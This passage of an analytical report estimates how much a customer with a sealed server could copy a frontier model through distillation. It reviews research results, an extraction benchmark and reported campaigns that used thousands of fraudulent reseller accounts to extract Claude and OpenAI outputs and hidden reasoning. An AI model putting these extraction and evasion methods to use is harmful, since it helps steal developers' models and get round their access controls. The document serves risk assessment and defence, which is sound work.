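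The most useful prompts are those the teacher usually answers correctly and the student usually does not. The student learns little from questions it can already answer, and if a question is too hard for the teacher, the student trains on a mistake. As the student improves, fewer of the original prompts remain useful. Libon and colleagues note that known campaigns used carefully designed prompts to draw out particular abilities or cover a wide range of tasks, and that producing such prompts at scale is costly.

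A large enterprise can take prompts from its own logs. If 20,000 employees each send the model ten prompts every working day, the company records about 50 million a year. Most will be routine, such as requests to shorten an email, and many will be near-duplicates. If one in a thousand is distinct and hard enough to be useful, that leaves 50,000 prompts, which the example server can answer in under six hours. If one in a hundred is useful, answering them takes a little over two days. In both cases the customer is limited by the supply of useful prompts, and it may already have the answers from the original conversations.

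Documents are another source of prompts. Engineering reports, contracts and support tickets contain problems that a model can turn into questions. Source code is especially valuable because a company often has automated tests for it, which a copier can use to check the teacher's answers and throw out the bad ones. But a company's documents mostly cover its own business. An insurer's files could supply plenty of prompts about claims but very few about chemistry, so they are much more likely to produce a copy of one skill than a copy of the teacher's general ability.

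The customer can also have a model write new tasks. This removes the limit on the number of prompts but not on their variety, since a model asked for a thousand problems tends to produce many versions of the same few. Harder tasks are more difficult to generate, because the model writing them may be unable to check whether they make sense or have a solution. Having the teacher write the tasks also takes server time. Writing an 800-token prompt adds about a fifth to the time needed to generate a 4,000-token answer.

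The data budget therefore depends on who the customer is. A software company or a research institute is likely to have many difficult, varied problems with checkable answers, while a call centre may have millions of logged requests but almost none hard enough to improve a strong student model. A developer can learn much more about this risk by asking what the customer's staff will use the model for than by counting the prompts in the logs.

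### Training the student

Libon and colleagues treat training the student as free because a provider can limit access to its model but can't control what copiers do on their own computers. Training does cost copiers money, but rarely enough to determine whether copying is feasible.

A standard approximation is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Take a student with 70 billion weights, trained once on a million prompts and answers, about 4.8 billion tokens in all:

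$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (4.8 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2 \times 10^{21} \text{ operations}$$

If each H200 sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, roughly 40% of its rated peak, eight of them finish the training in about a week. At NVIDIA's $1.41 an hour per GPU, that costs about $2,000, and even at several times the price it would be under $10,000. With only 50,000 answers, training takes about nine hours. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for the most capable general-purpose models at $10^{25}$ operations, about 5,000 times as many as the week-long run uses.

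Fine-tuning on this scale is routine. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* compares two AMD accelerators and one from NVIDIA, in sets of eight, on a test that fine-tunes a 70-billion-weight Llama model with LoRA. This technique trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The developer's software controls the sealed server's GPUs, so the copier probably can't use them for this work and needs a second machine or rented ones. A student as large as the best open models needs several servers just to hold its weights during training.

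The extensive reinforcement learning that Lambert describes can take far more computation than the fine-tuning, because the student has to write its own attempts at each problem. If it makes 500 attempts at each of 50,000 problems, at 4,000 tokens an attempt, it writes 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as in the million collected answers. A server that writes 10,000 tokens a second would take almost four months. More machines would shorten that, and the copier doesn't need the sealed model for any of this work, so it can continue after the developer has withdrawn the model.

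## Estimating how much a student model learns from those answers

How much a customer gains from a million answers depends on how much the student learns from each one. Researchers measure this by training a student on a known number of answers and testing it before and after. Some students have gained nothing from thousands of answers, while others have closed most of the performance gap with their teacher.

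### A brief history, 2023 to 2025

Researchers began training open models on ChatGPT's answers in 2023. According to Jiang's *DistillGuard* (2026), Stanford's Alpaca was trained on 52,000 instructions and answers written by GPT-3.5, and Vicuna on 70,000 conversations that users had shared online. Vicuna's developers claimed it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed why such claims were misleading. The researchers trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT data, which the example server could write in about four hours. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. However, the students had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy layout but not its facts. They scored no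 higher on tests of knowledge and programming than before this training, and more data did not help.

Two results in the same study pointed to what would work later. A student trained on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in one factual test came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Starting from a larger model steadily raised scores, while extra imitation data did not.

By early 2025, several developers had released models that showed users their reasoning traces, including DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek also released small student models trained on R1's traces. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) then released a series of public trace collections, and *OpenThoughts* reports how the same student did on each. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion ("7B") weights. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.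 The scores are percentages, and the last column is a plain average of the four.

| Traces used in training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 8.0 | 24.6 | 36.2 | 21.0 |
| 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 | 27.4 | 21.6 |
| 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 | 38.8 | 34.4 |
| 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 | 56.3 | 50.7 |
| 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 64.5 | 60.1 |

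With 17,000 traces, the student's average score rose by almost nothing, and it got worse at programming. With a million, its average score more than doubled. But the largest collection has only a fifth more traces than the one before it, so most of its nine-point lead probably comes from better questions and a change of teacher from R1 to QwQ-32B.

Other groups got results from far less data. The s1 project of 2025 used about 1,000 hard, carefully chosen problems, and *NaturalThoughts* (2025) confirms that a small, well-selected set from a strong teacher can pass on a good deal of reasoning skill. Guha and colleagues still got higher scores with their larger collections than with s1's. A thousand examples seem to be enough to get a capable model to reason at length, but it can learn more from a larger set.

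The main change since 2023 is that the answers are now traces, which contain the steps as well as the result, so the student practises a method instead of memorising a reply. The students were also stronger to begin with, and the researchers tested them on the same kinds of problem they had collected answers for. None of these studies separates the three causes. The 2023 finding still holds where the training data gives no help. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many fields, the student trained on 1.2 million traces scored 10.2%, down from 12.7% before training.

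### How much of the gap students have closed

Few studies publish all three scores needed to compute the share of the gap closed. Four more come close enough to be useful.

In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion weights, as the teacher and models with 7 or 8 billion weights as students. They asked each training question in ten wordings, which makes about 75,000 answers for each mathematics test and 200,000 for programming. They don't give the teacher's scores, but the share must be at least what it would be if the teacher had scored 100%.

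Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained five student models on 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat to ordinary chat prompts and used GPT-4o to score the results. They compared plain imitation with their own method, which adds a critic network that learns to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's and rewards the student for answers it can't distinguish from the teacher's.

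Jiang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 answers that Qwen3-14B generated with its thinking mode off. He reports the teacher's scores but not the student's scores before this training. Guha and colleagues tested the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 500 mathematics problems, and it scored 70.8%.

*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly reports the share of the gap closed, which it calls distillation effectiveness. Its teachers mark the student's own attempts token by token. The table's figures for the student's start (19) and the teacher (42) are derived from other numbers in the paper.

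| Teacher → student | Answers | Test | Before | After | Teacher | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 → Qwen2.5-7B | 114,000 | GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 44.1 | 71.5 | 0.42 |
| QwQ-32B → Qwen2.5-7B | 1.2 million | GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 53.7 | below 71.5 | above 0.62 |
| Qwen3.5-397B → Llama-3.1-8B | 75,000 | GSM8K, school mathematics | 43.6 | 73.4 | at most 100 | at least 0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-397B → Llama-3.1-8B | 75,000 | MATH, competition problems | 13.5 | 28.2 | at most 100 | at least 0.17 |
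| Qwen3.5-397B → Qwen2.5-7B | 200,000 | HumanEval, programming | 56.7 | 72.0 | at most 100 | at least 0.35 |
| Qwen3-14B → Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | MATH-500 | 70.8 | 67.8 | 78.4 | below 0 |
| GPT-5-Chat → Qwen2.5-14B, imitation | 200,000 | Chat, judged | 50.0 | 50.6 | 51.7 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5-Chat → Qwen2.5-14B, with critic | 200,000 | Chat, judged | 50.0 | 52.1 | 51.7 | 1.24 |
| Qwen3-14B → Qwen3-4B | Teacher marks 51,200 attempts | Seven mathematics and science tests | 19 | 29 | 42 | 0.45 |

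The rows for R1 and QwQ-32B both use R1's published score as the teacher's score. Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B is weaker than R1 on these benchmarks, so its student's true share is probably higher than 0.62. Different laboratories can also report very different scores for the same model. The 7-billion-weight student that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces scored 49.1% on GPQA in the figures that Ho cites, but 33.2% when Guha and colleagues tested it. An error of that size could move a share by 0.3, so the shares in these two rows and Jiang's are rough.

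The chat scores give the highest share but are the weakest evidence. Before any distillation, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights scored 45.8, less than six points behind GPT-5-Chat, so the test barely separates a tiny model from a commercial one. It also relies on the kind of impression that misled the crowd workers in 2023. Chi and colleagues picked the saved version of each student with the best GPT-4o score, which inflates the result. On a separate set of prompts, plain imitation lowered the 14-billion-weight student's score from 49.1 to 48.2.

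The students in Diao and colleagues' work start with low scores partly because they had not yet learned to follow instructions and the tests gave them no worked examples. Some of their improvement therefore comes from learning to answer in the expected form. A copier who starts from an open model that already follows instructions would see a smaller gain. A fair first guess is that a student with 7 or 8 billion weights, trained on 100,000 or more answers that cover one skill well, would close about half the gap, though the true figure could be much higher or lower.

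### Six methods on equal terms

These studies used different students, prompts and tests, so a better result may reflect an easier set-up. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, a benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues from October 2026, holds those conditions fixed. The teacher is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the student is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the copier sees only text. (The benchmark also tests ten defences, among them altered outputs and detectors of copying.)

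Liu and colleagues built a pool of 100,000 prompts. Four-fifths are ordinary user requests from a public chat collection, and the rest are questions on mathematics, science, general knowledge and common sense. They compared six methods.

- SeqKD is plain imitation. The student trains to reproduce the teacher's full answers.
- Model Leeching puts each prompt into a template, cuts the bare answer out of the reply, and trains on that alone.
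- QEDKS starts from three seed questions and generates its own from templates and follow-ups to the teacher's replies.
- LoRD has the student write two candidate answers and trains it on comparisons between them and the teacher's answer.
- SODA takes the SeqKD student and trains it to prefer the teacher's answer to its own.
- GAD is the critic method of Chi and colleagues.

All six had a budget of 1,000 queries, and four also ran with 100 and 10,000. Accuracy is the average over six tests, five multiple-choice and one of school mathematics. Similarity measures how close in meaning the student's answers to 3,000 open-ended prompts are to the teacher's. A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated text scores about 0.

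| Method | Accuracy, 100 queries | Accuracy, 1,000 | Accuracy, 10,000 | Similarity, 100 | Similarity, 1,000 | Similarity, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7% | 61.1% | 60.5% | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7% | 61.1% | 56.3% | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.9% | 59.1% | 57.7% | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |
| SODA | 60.9% | 61.1% | 61.4% | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
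| LoRD | not run | 57.4% | not run | not run | 0.289 | not run |
| GAD | not run | 55.8% | not run | not run | 0.148 | not run |

Increasing the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 did not produce a clearly better student. SODA gained half a point, SeqKD stayed level, and the other two methods scored lower. The SeqKD student also repeated itself more. About 12% of the four-word runs in its answers were repeats with 100 queries, and about 46% with 10,000. On average, the more elaborate methods did no better than simple imitation, but results on individual tests differed widely. At 1,000 queries, GAD had the best score on school mathematics, 86%, and the worst on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, 35%. Model Leeching had the best MMLU score, 63%, and the worst mathematics score, 77%.

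The benchmark gives no scores for the teacher or the untrained student, so it can't be used to compute what share of the gap between them training closed. The student's score of 60.7% after training on 100 answers is probably close to its untrained score. SeqKD updates the weights once for every 32 answers and goes through the data once, so 100 answers produce about three small updates, which can hardly have changed the student. If the two scores are close, training on 10,000 answers taught the student nothing that these tests measure.

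### From thousands of answers to millions

The example server would generate the benchmark's largest budget of answers, at up to 1,536 tokens each, in under half an hour. An assessor worried about a customer collecting millions of answers can't assume that the flat trend continues at that scale.

Most of the prompts are everyday chat requests, while the tests cover science, general knowledge and mathematics. Gudibande and colleagues had the same mismatch and the same flat result. The teacher isn't a reasoning model, so its answers contain no long reasoning traces. Liu and colleagues kept each method's training settings the same at every budget, but settings that suit 1,000 answers may be harmful at 10,000. GAD probably did poorly because it had too few answers, since Chi and colleagues gave it 200 times as many.

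With traces, by contrast, the average in the OpenThoughts table hardly changes between zero and 17,000, then rises by almost 40 points by 1.2 million. Anyone who had stopped at 17,000 would have reached the benchmark's conclusion. *NaturalThoughts* reports a steadier rise. It also used a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 student, and it kept the selection rule the same while increasing the number of traces from 10,000 to 100,000. The student's score rose from 40.5% to 43.7% on GPQA Diamond and from 78.4% to 80.8% on MATH-500. If another tenfold increase added as much, a million traces would bring the student to about 47% on GPQA. The million-trace student of Guha and colleagues did score 47%, but this may be a coincidence because the questions were different.

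On this evidence, each tenfold increase in well-chosen answers raises the student's score by a few points, and better questions can raise it more. The benchmark is good evidence that a few thousand answers to random chat prompts won't improve an already competent student, but it can't show that a hardware-protected model is safe from a customer who asks it a million hard problems.

### The student's size and the teacher's

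Larger students learn more. Acikgoz and colleagues paired three students, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, with three teachers of 8, 14 and 32 billion. For every teacher, larger students closed a larger share of the gap between student and teacher. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports a similar result for students trained on a stronger teacher's solutions. A student with 1.7 billion weights did not match the teacher even with more solutions or longer training, and updating all of its weights instead of a small added set helped only a little. A student with 4 billion weights surpassed the teacher.

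A bigger or stronger teacher doesn't always produce a much better student. When Acikgoz and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-weight teacher with the 32-billion one, their largest student's score fell from 32.7% to 29.3%, and the share of the gap it closed fell from 0.65 to 0.43. *ScaleDiff* (2025) trained on about 192,000 solutions and found that a teacher with 235 billion weights was only slightly better than one with 8 billion. Guha and colleagues got better students from QwQ-32B than from the stronger R1. One explanation, from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is the small model learnability gap. A strong teacher's reasoning can be too long, too complex or too different in style for a small student to absorb, so the student learns better from a weaker teacher's simpler reasoning.

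For a student with 7 billion weights, a free 8- or 32-billion-weight teacher may therefore work about as well as the sealed model. The sealed model's answers become valuable when the student is large enough to use them, so a customer that could train a student the size of the best open models is a more serious concern than one that wants a small model for its laptops.

### Which questions, and how many answers to each

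Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on data selection, most of them with 31,600 traces. When they changed only the source of the questions, average mathematics scores ranged from 38.6% with a poor source to 58.8% with the best, and average programming scores ranged from 7.0% to 27.5%. One or two excellent sources worked better than a mixture of eight or sixteen. Filtering out answers that looked wrong made no significant difference, but choosing harder questions, or questions that a model answered at length, helped. In *NaturalThoughts*, the most useful questions were those on which different models disagreed.

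Useful prompts are scarce (the estimate for a large company was 50,000), so it matters whether a copier can reuse them. *SIEVE* (2026) found that, at small scale, 4,096 questions with one answer each beat 512 questions with eight answers each, although the total number of answers was about the same. Repeated answers became more useful once the questions were varied enough. Guha and colleagues found that sampling several answers to each question could enlarge a collection at least sixteenfold, with large gains. Sixteen answers to each of the company's 50,000 prompts would make 800,000 answers, which the example server could generate in less than four days.

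Libon and colleagues saw little benefit from repeated answers by an unaltered teacher, but they used school mathematics problems, and a student soon learns all it can from an easy problem. A hard problem that needs a long trace can be approached in many ways, so a second or tenth attempt may contain something new.

How the teacher writes also affects how much the student learns. *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025) collected verified answers from three teachers to the same 1.89 million prompts and trained a student on each teacher's answers. The student whose teacher varied most in answer length consistently outperformed the other two, and it wrote longer answers to harder problems.

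### Traces, probabilities and the teacher as judge

In mathematics, much of a student model's gain comes from the teacher's reasoning traces. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on answers from three commercial models. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 0.8% to 3.4% when it trained on questions and final answers alone, and to between 52% and 55% when it trained on traces. The advantage of traces was much smaller on the harder MATH problems, where accuracy rose from 1.0% to 11.3% with final answers and to between 12.1% and 16.3% with traces. A student this small may not be able to use reasoning on hard problems.

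Jiang found a similar contrast between subjects. Removing the worked steps from the teacher's answers cut the student model's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4% but slightly raised its programming score, probably because a program already contains its own solution. Removing the steps also cut the teacher's own mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%. The stripped answers were often wrong or unusable, so the fall in the student's score overstates the value of the steps.

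Plain imitation suffers from exposure bias. During training, the student always continues the teacher's text, which is usually correct, but in use it continues its own, and after a mistake that text is unlike anything it was trained on. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the attempt and the teacher judge it.

The most informative kind of judgement uses the teacher's probabilities for the next token at each point in the student's attempt. Training moves the student towards the tokens that the teacher rates as likely. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) found that the 16 most likely tokens were enough to guide a student with 1.7 billion weights, and that a teacher with 4 billion weights worked about as well as one with 14 billion. A developer can block this method by returning only text.

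A copier who sees only text can train the student on its own attempts in two ways. The critic method trains a separate judge on stored answers, so it needs the teacher only once. In Chi and colleagues' tests, it beat plain imitation for all five students, and a 3-billion-weight student trained this way about matched a 7-billion-weight one trained by imitation. It also beat imitation on prompts from other collections, where imitation often helped little. The copier can instead ask the teacher to grade each attempt in words. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) calls this effective but expensive, because the copier has to query the teacher throughout training.

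For a customer with a sealed server and an unlimited licence, that expense almost disappears. Suppose a student makes four attempts at each of 50,000 problems, and the teacher writes 500 tokens of comment on each attempt. The comments total 100 million tokens, which the example server could write in under three hours, plus the time to read the attempts. Repeating this 50 times would take about six days. Someone copying a hosted model would pay $50,000 for the comments from all 50 rounds at $10 per million tokens, and more for sending the attempts. Any advantage of having the teacher as judge ends when the developer withdraws the model.

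### Reinforcement learning after copying

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can raise a distilled student's scores further. Guha and colleagues tested two models, AceReason and Skywork, that began as DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight student of R1 and then went through reinforcement learning on 57,000 and 119,000 problems respectively. They averaged 52.9% and 51.6% across 12 tests, compared with 42.9% for the original student.

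Acikgoz and colleagues show that the order of training steps affects the outcome. Their student's score started at about 19%, and distillation from a 14-billion-weight teacher raised it to 29%. Adding a short round of ordinary imitation before distillation raised the best result to 35.4%. Reinforcement learning on its own, with a program checking the answers, brought the student to 38.5%, 3.6 points below the teacher. Distilling from the same teacher into this stronger student then lowered its score to 28.4%. The student's writing kept getting closer to the teacher's while it got worse at solving the problems.

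That result weakens the case that the teacher's answers are what matters. On problems that a program can check, reinforcement learning alone closed about 84% of the gap, more than distillation did. Acikgoz and colleagues also found that distillation is a better starting point for reinforcement learning than imitation is, and that this advantage grows with computing power. *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026) found that imitating commercial models did not improve students that were already good at programming, and sometimes made them worse, while reinforcement learning on tasks built from the teachers' verified work improved them. A copier with a strong student may therefore get the most from a sealed model by having it write and check problems.

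### What the experiments leave out

Almost all of the tests described here use short problems, and the few results on long agentic tasks conflict. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight student on a 27-billion-weight teacher's verified work on software repositories. The student solved 23 of 46 tasks on average, compared with 20 before training, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Training it on every action the teacher took worked less well than training it only on the edits to files, so a lot of a long record of tool use may not help the student learn. The training set was small, and the researchers had cut many of the records short.

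*D-Skill* (2026) reports much better results without changing the student's weights. It turns a teacher's records into written instructions that the student reads before each task. On household tasks in a simulated text world, one student's score rose from 59.0% to 84.2% and another's from 55.2% to 83.3%, which closed about 85% of the gap to DeepSeek V4 Pro. Results were similar on spreadsheet tasks and with a second teacher, GPT-5.6 Terra. The instructions are an ordinary text file that the customer keeps after the developer withdraws the sealed model, although this is not distillation in the usual sense. They probably work best for a student that can already do most of the steps, on tasks that resemble those in the records.

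The students are also small. Most have between 1 and 14 billion weights, and the largest that Guha and colleagues describe has 32 billion, while the best open models have hundreds of billions or more. A scaling law, an equation that predicts performance from size and computing power, might in principle bridge the difference. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) provide one for distillation in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They find that when a teacher already exists, as it always does for someone copying a sealed model, distillation beats pretraining on raw text up to an amount of computing power that grows with the student's size. But a copier would start from a finished open model, which this comparison doesn't cover, and train it on comparatively few answers.

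Using small students could bias the estimate in either direction. A large student learns more from a strong teacher's answers, so it could close a larger share of the gap than these experiments suggest. But it also starts much closer to the sealed model, and the remaining gap may consist mostly of long, difficult tasks, for which there is the least evidence that answers alone are enough.

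## Checking the estimate against copying campaigns on hosted models

Companies that copy a rival's hosted model can train much larger student models than the experiments used, and they mostly collect records of long tasks. US developers and government agencies have accused a growing number of Chinese companies of such copying. The accusers' reports help to check how many answers a serious copier wants and what it asks for, but they are much weaker evidence of how much the copier's model improves.

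### What the developers counted

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which attributes over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI companies. MiniMax sent about four-fifths of the exchanges. DeepSeek sent under 1%, but it used some of them to have Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could serve as scores in reinforcement learning. It used others to have Claude write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer.

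Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that manage large pools of accounts. Each account averaged about 700 exchanges, few enough to look like ordinary use. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers.

Google has reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that sought reasoning traces, according to *Adversarial Distillation: China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities*, a June 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). CNAS also cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges represent 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, much more than the 4,000 per answer assumed for the example server. Agentic exchanges are long, which may explain the difference.

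OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a smaller campaign that targeted the hidden reasoning of the company's models. The activity began on 1 July and rose sharply to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI then found related activity across more than 15,000 users and says it had stopped all of it by 28 July.

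The table shows how long a sealed server would take to generate as much text as each campaign collected, assuming Lambert's range of tokens per exchange fits every campaign.

| Alleged copier | Reported by | Exchanges | Mainly sought | 8 H200 | 8 B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Anthropic | 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | 141–376 days | 24–64 days |
| Moonshot AI, maker of the Kimi models | Anthropic | 3.4 million | Agentic work, coding, computer vision | 37–98 days | 6–17 days |
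| DeepSeek | Anthropic | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading | 2–4 days | 7–18 hours |
| Unnamed | Google | 100,000 | Reasoning traces | 1–3 days | 5–12 hours |
| In part, people linked to Moonshot AI | OpenAI | 16,000 in two days | Hidden reasoning | 4–11 hours | 1–2 hours |

One server could therefore match most of these campaigns in days or weeks, and MiniMax's in one to twelve months. If Lambert's figures include the prompts, the server would need less time, because it processes prompts much faster than it generates text.

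Later reports describe more campaigns. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. ThePrint reports that Anthropic says it disrupted campaigns by seven China-based AI companies in that period, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and that it called the one it linked to Alibaba the largest. If Anthropic ranked them by number of exchanges, that campaign was bigger than MiniMax's. OpenAI returned to the subject on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. It now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the pace rose significantly over the summer, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. CNAS points out that published counts include only campaigns developers detected and disclosed, so the true volume is probably larger.

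### From requests to a trained model

A developer can count requests in its own logs fairly reliably, but it has to infer who sent them and can't see what the sender did with the answers.

Anthropic claims high confidence in its attributions, which it based on internet addresses, the technical data attached to each request and, in some cases, other companies' observations of the same actors. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff. The evidence that the answers went into training is strongest for MiniMax. Anthropic noticed that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and the timing fitted MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. However, Anthropic published its conclusions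 without the records behind them, so outsiders can't check them.

OpenAI has published less. It attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working for Moonshot, but gave no technical evidence and was unsure whether all the activity was connected. It told the news site CyberScoop that it was withholding further detail for security reasons (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). Earlier, Microsoft's security team noticed accounts possibly linked to DeepSeek pulling large amounts of data from OpenAI's service, and the two firms blocked them, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts*. OpenAI later told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to access US models, Just Security reports.

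In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They also advised US developers to alter the answers they give to suspected copiers.

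The advisory lists the models that each company allegedly copied, but some entries are odd. It names GPT-5 as a source for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, which is strange because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but they don't explain. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI offers as a free download. The agencies may have better evidence that they haven't published, but the public lists are a poor guide to which models were trained on which others' outputs.

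The clearest proof that Chinese developers train on US models' answers comes from their own publications. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers prove that the practice is real, at a scale of thousands of examples, but not that Alibaba ran the campaign that Anthropic describes.

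The newest accusations have the least support. In October 2026 the news outlet The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on the answers of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, to train their latest models. Nobody had published server logs, account records or training data that would confirm this, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). Similar-sounding answers would not be enough to confirm it, since two models can write alike without one having trained on the other.

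Neither company had publicly confirmed the report. Moonshot has previously denied using distillation to develop its models. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, Chinese officials told US counterparts in July that distillation is a standard technique and that they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual-property theft, but they made no commitments. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the US campaign as a sign of unease about China's open models. The accusations mostly concern breaches of the developers' terms of service.

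### How much the copying contributed

The three US agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, and claim that it shortens development and cuts its cost significantly. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The White House science office made a similar accusation in an April memo, quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals. It described tens of thousands of proxy accounts that "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models".

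The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. CNAS similarly argues that capable firms in a fiercely competitive market would be making a remarkable mistake if copying weren't worthwhile. That is a reasonable argument that copying helps, but a company could rationally buy the answers for a modest improvement because they are cheap. At $10 per million tokens, even 400 billion tokens cost $4 million, while CNAS puts the cost of a large training run today at hundreds of millions.

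CNAS also argues that, even split equally among the three companies, the tokens exceed "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for the supervised fine-tuning of R1. An equal split of Lambert's range gives each company 8 to 21 times as much, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The actual split was very unequal. If exchanges were equally long for all three companies, MiniMax collected 19 to 51 times R1's fine-tuning data, while DeepSeek collected only 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the 6.4 billion used for R1. The comparison supports the argument for MiniMax but weakens it for DeepSeek, at least for the traffic Anthropic caught.

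CNAS has further evidence, but each piece could be explained another way. A Fudan researcher, Wang Xiang, has urged Chinese companies to stop relying on "shortcuts", which could mean several things besides distillation. CNAS also notes that China has few companies selling expert-made training data, and suggests that developers use distilled data instead. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, a commentator's essay, argues that such businesses are easy to start, so Chinese suppliers would meet the demand if developers could no longer copy. The author expects a cut-off to be a temporary setback that would hurt independent AI companies more than the big technology firms, which have plenty of their own data.

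Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher's blog post, makes the technical case for that view. It argues that a strong model's answers are an efficient way to start a student on reasoning, especially early in training, but that the effect of copying has been oversold and losing access would not slow Chinese developers much. The experiment in which reinforcement learning closed more of the gap than distillation did fits this account.

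Lambert describes today's distillation as training on synthetic data, meaning text written by a stronger model, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* In *The Distillation Panic* (2026), he objects that the phrase "distillation attacks" lumps this standard technique together with abuses such as using false identities and tricking a model into revealing its reasoning. If a company trained on a mixture of text from its own models, open models and Claude, an estimate that counts all of it as copying from Claude exaggerates Claude's contribution.

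### Why outsiders can't isolate the contribution

Training the same model twice, once with the copied answers and once without, would measure how much they contribute. According to CNAS, nobody outside the companies can do this, because outsiders lack the company's starting model, its private training data and the copied answers. A full-scale comparison would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and its result might not apply to the next generation of models or to newer methods, such as using the teacher as a grader.

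Strong open-weight models make the source of an improvement even harder to identify. In his essay on how developers use distillation today, Lambert points out that a company can now learn from the best open models without using Claude or GPT. Those open models may themselves have learned from US models, so a company could benefit from copied answers without collecting any, and its developers might not know.

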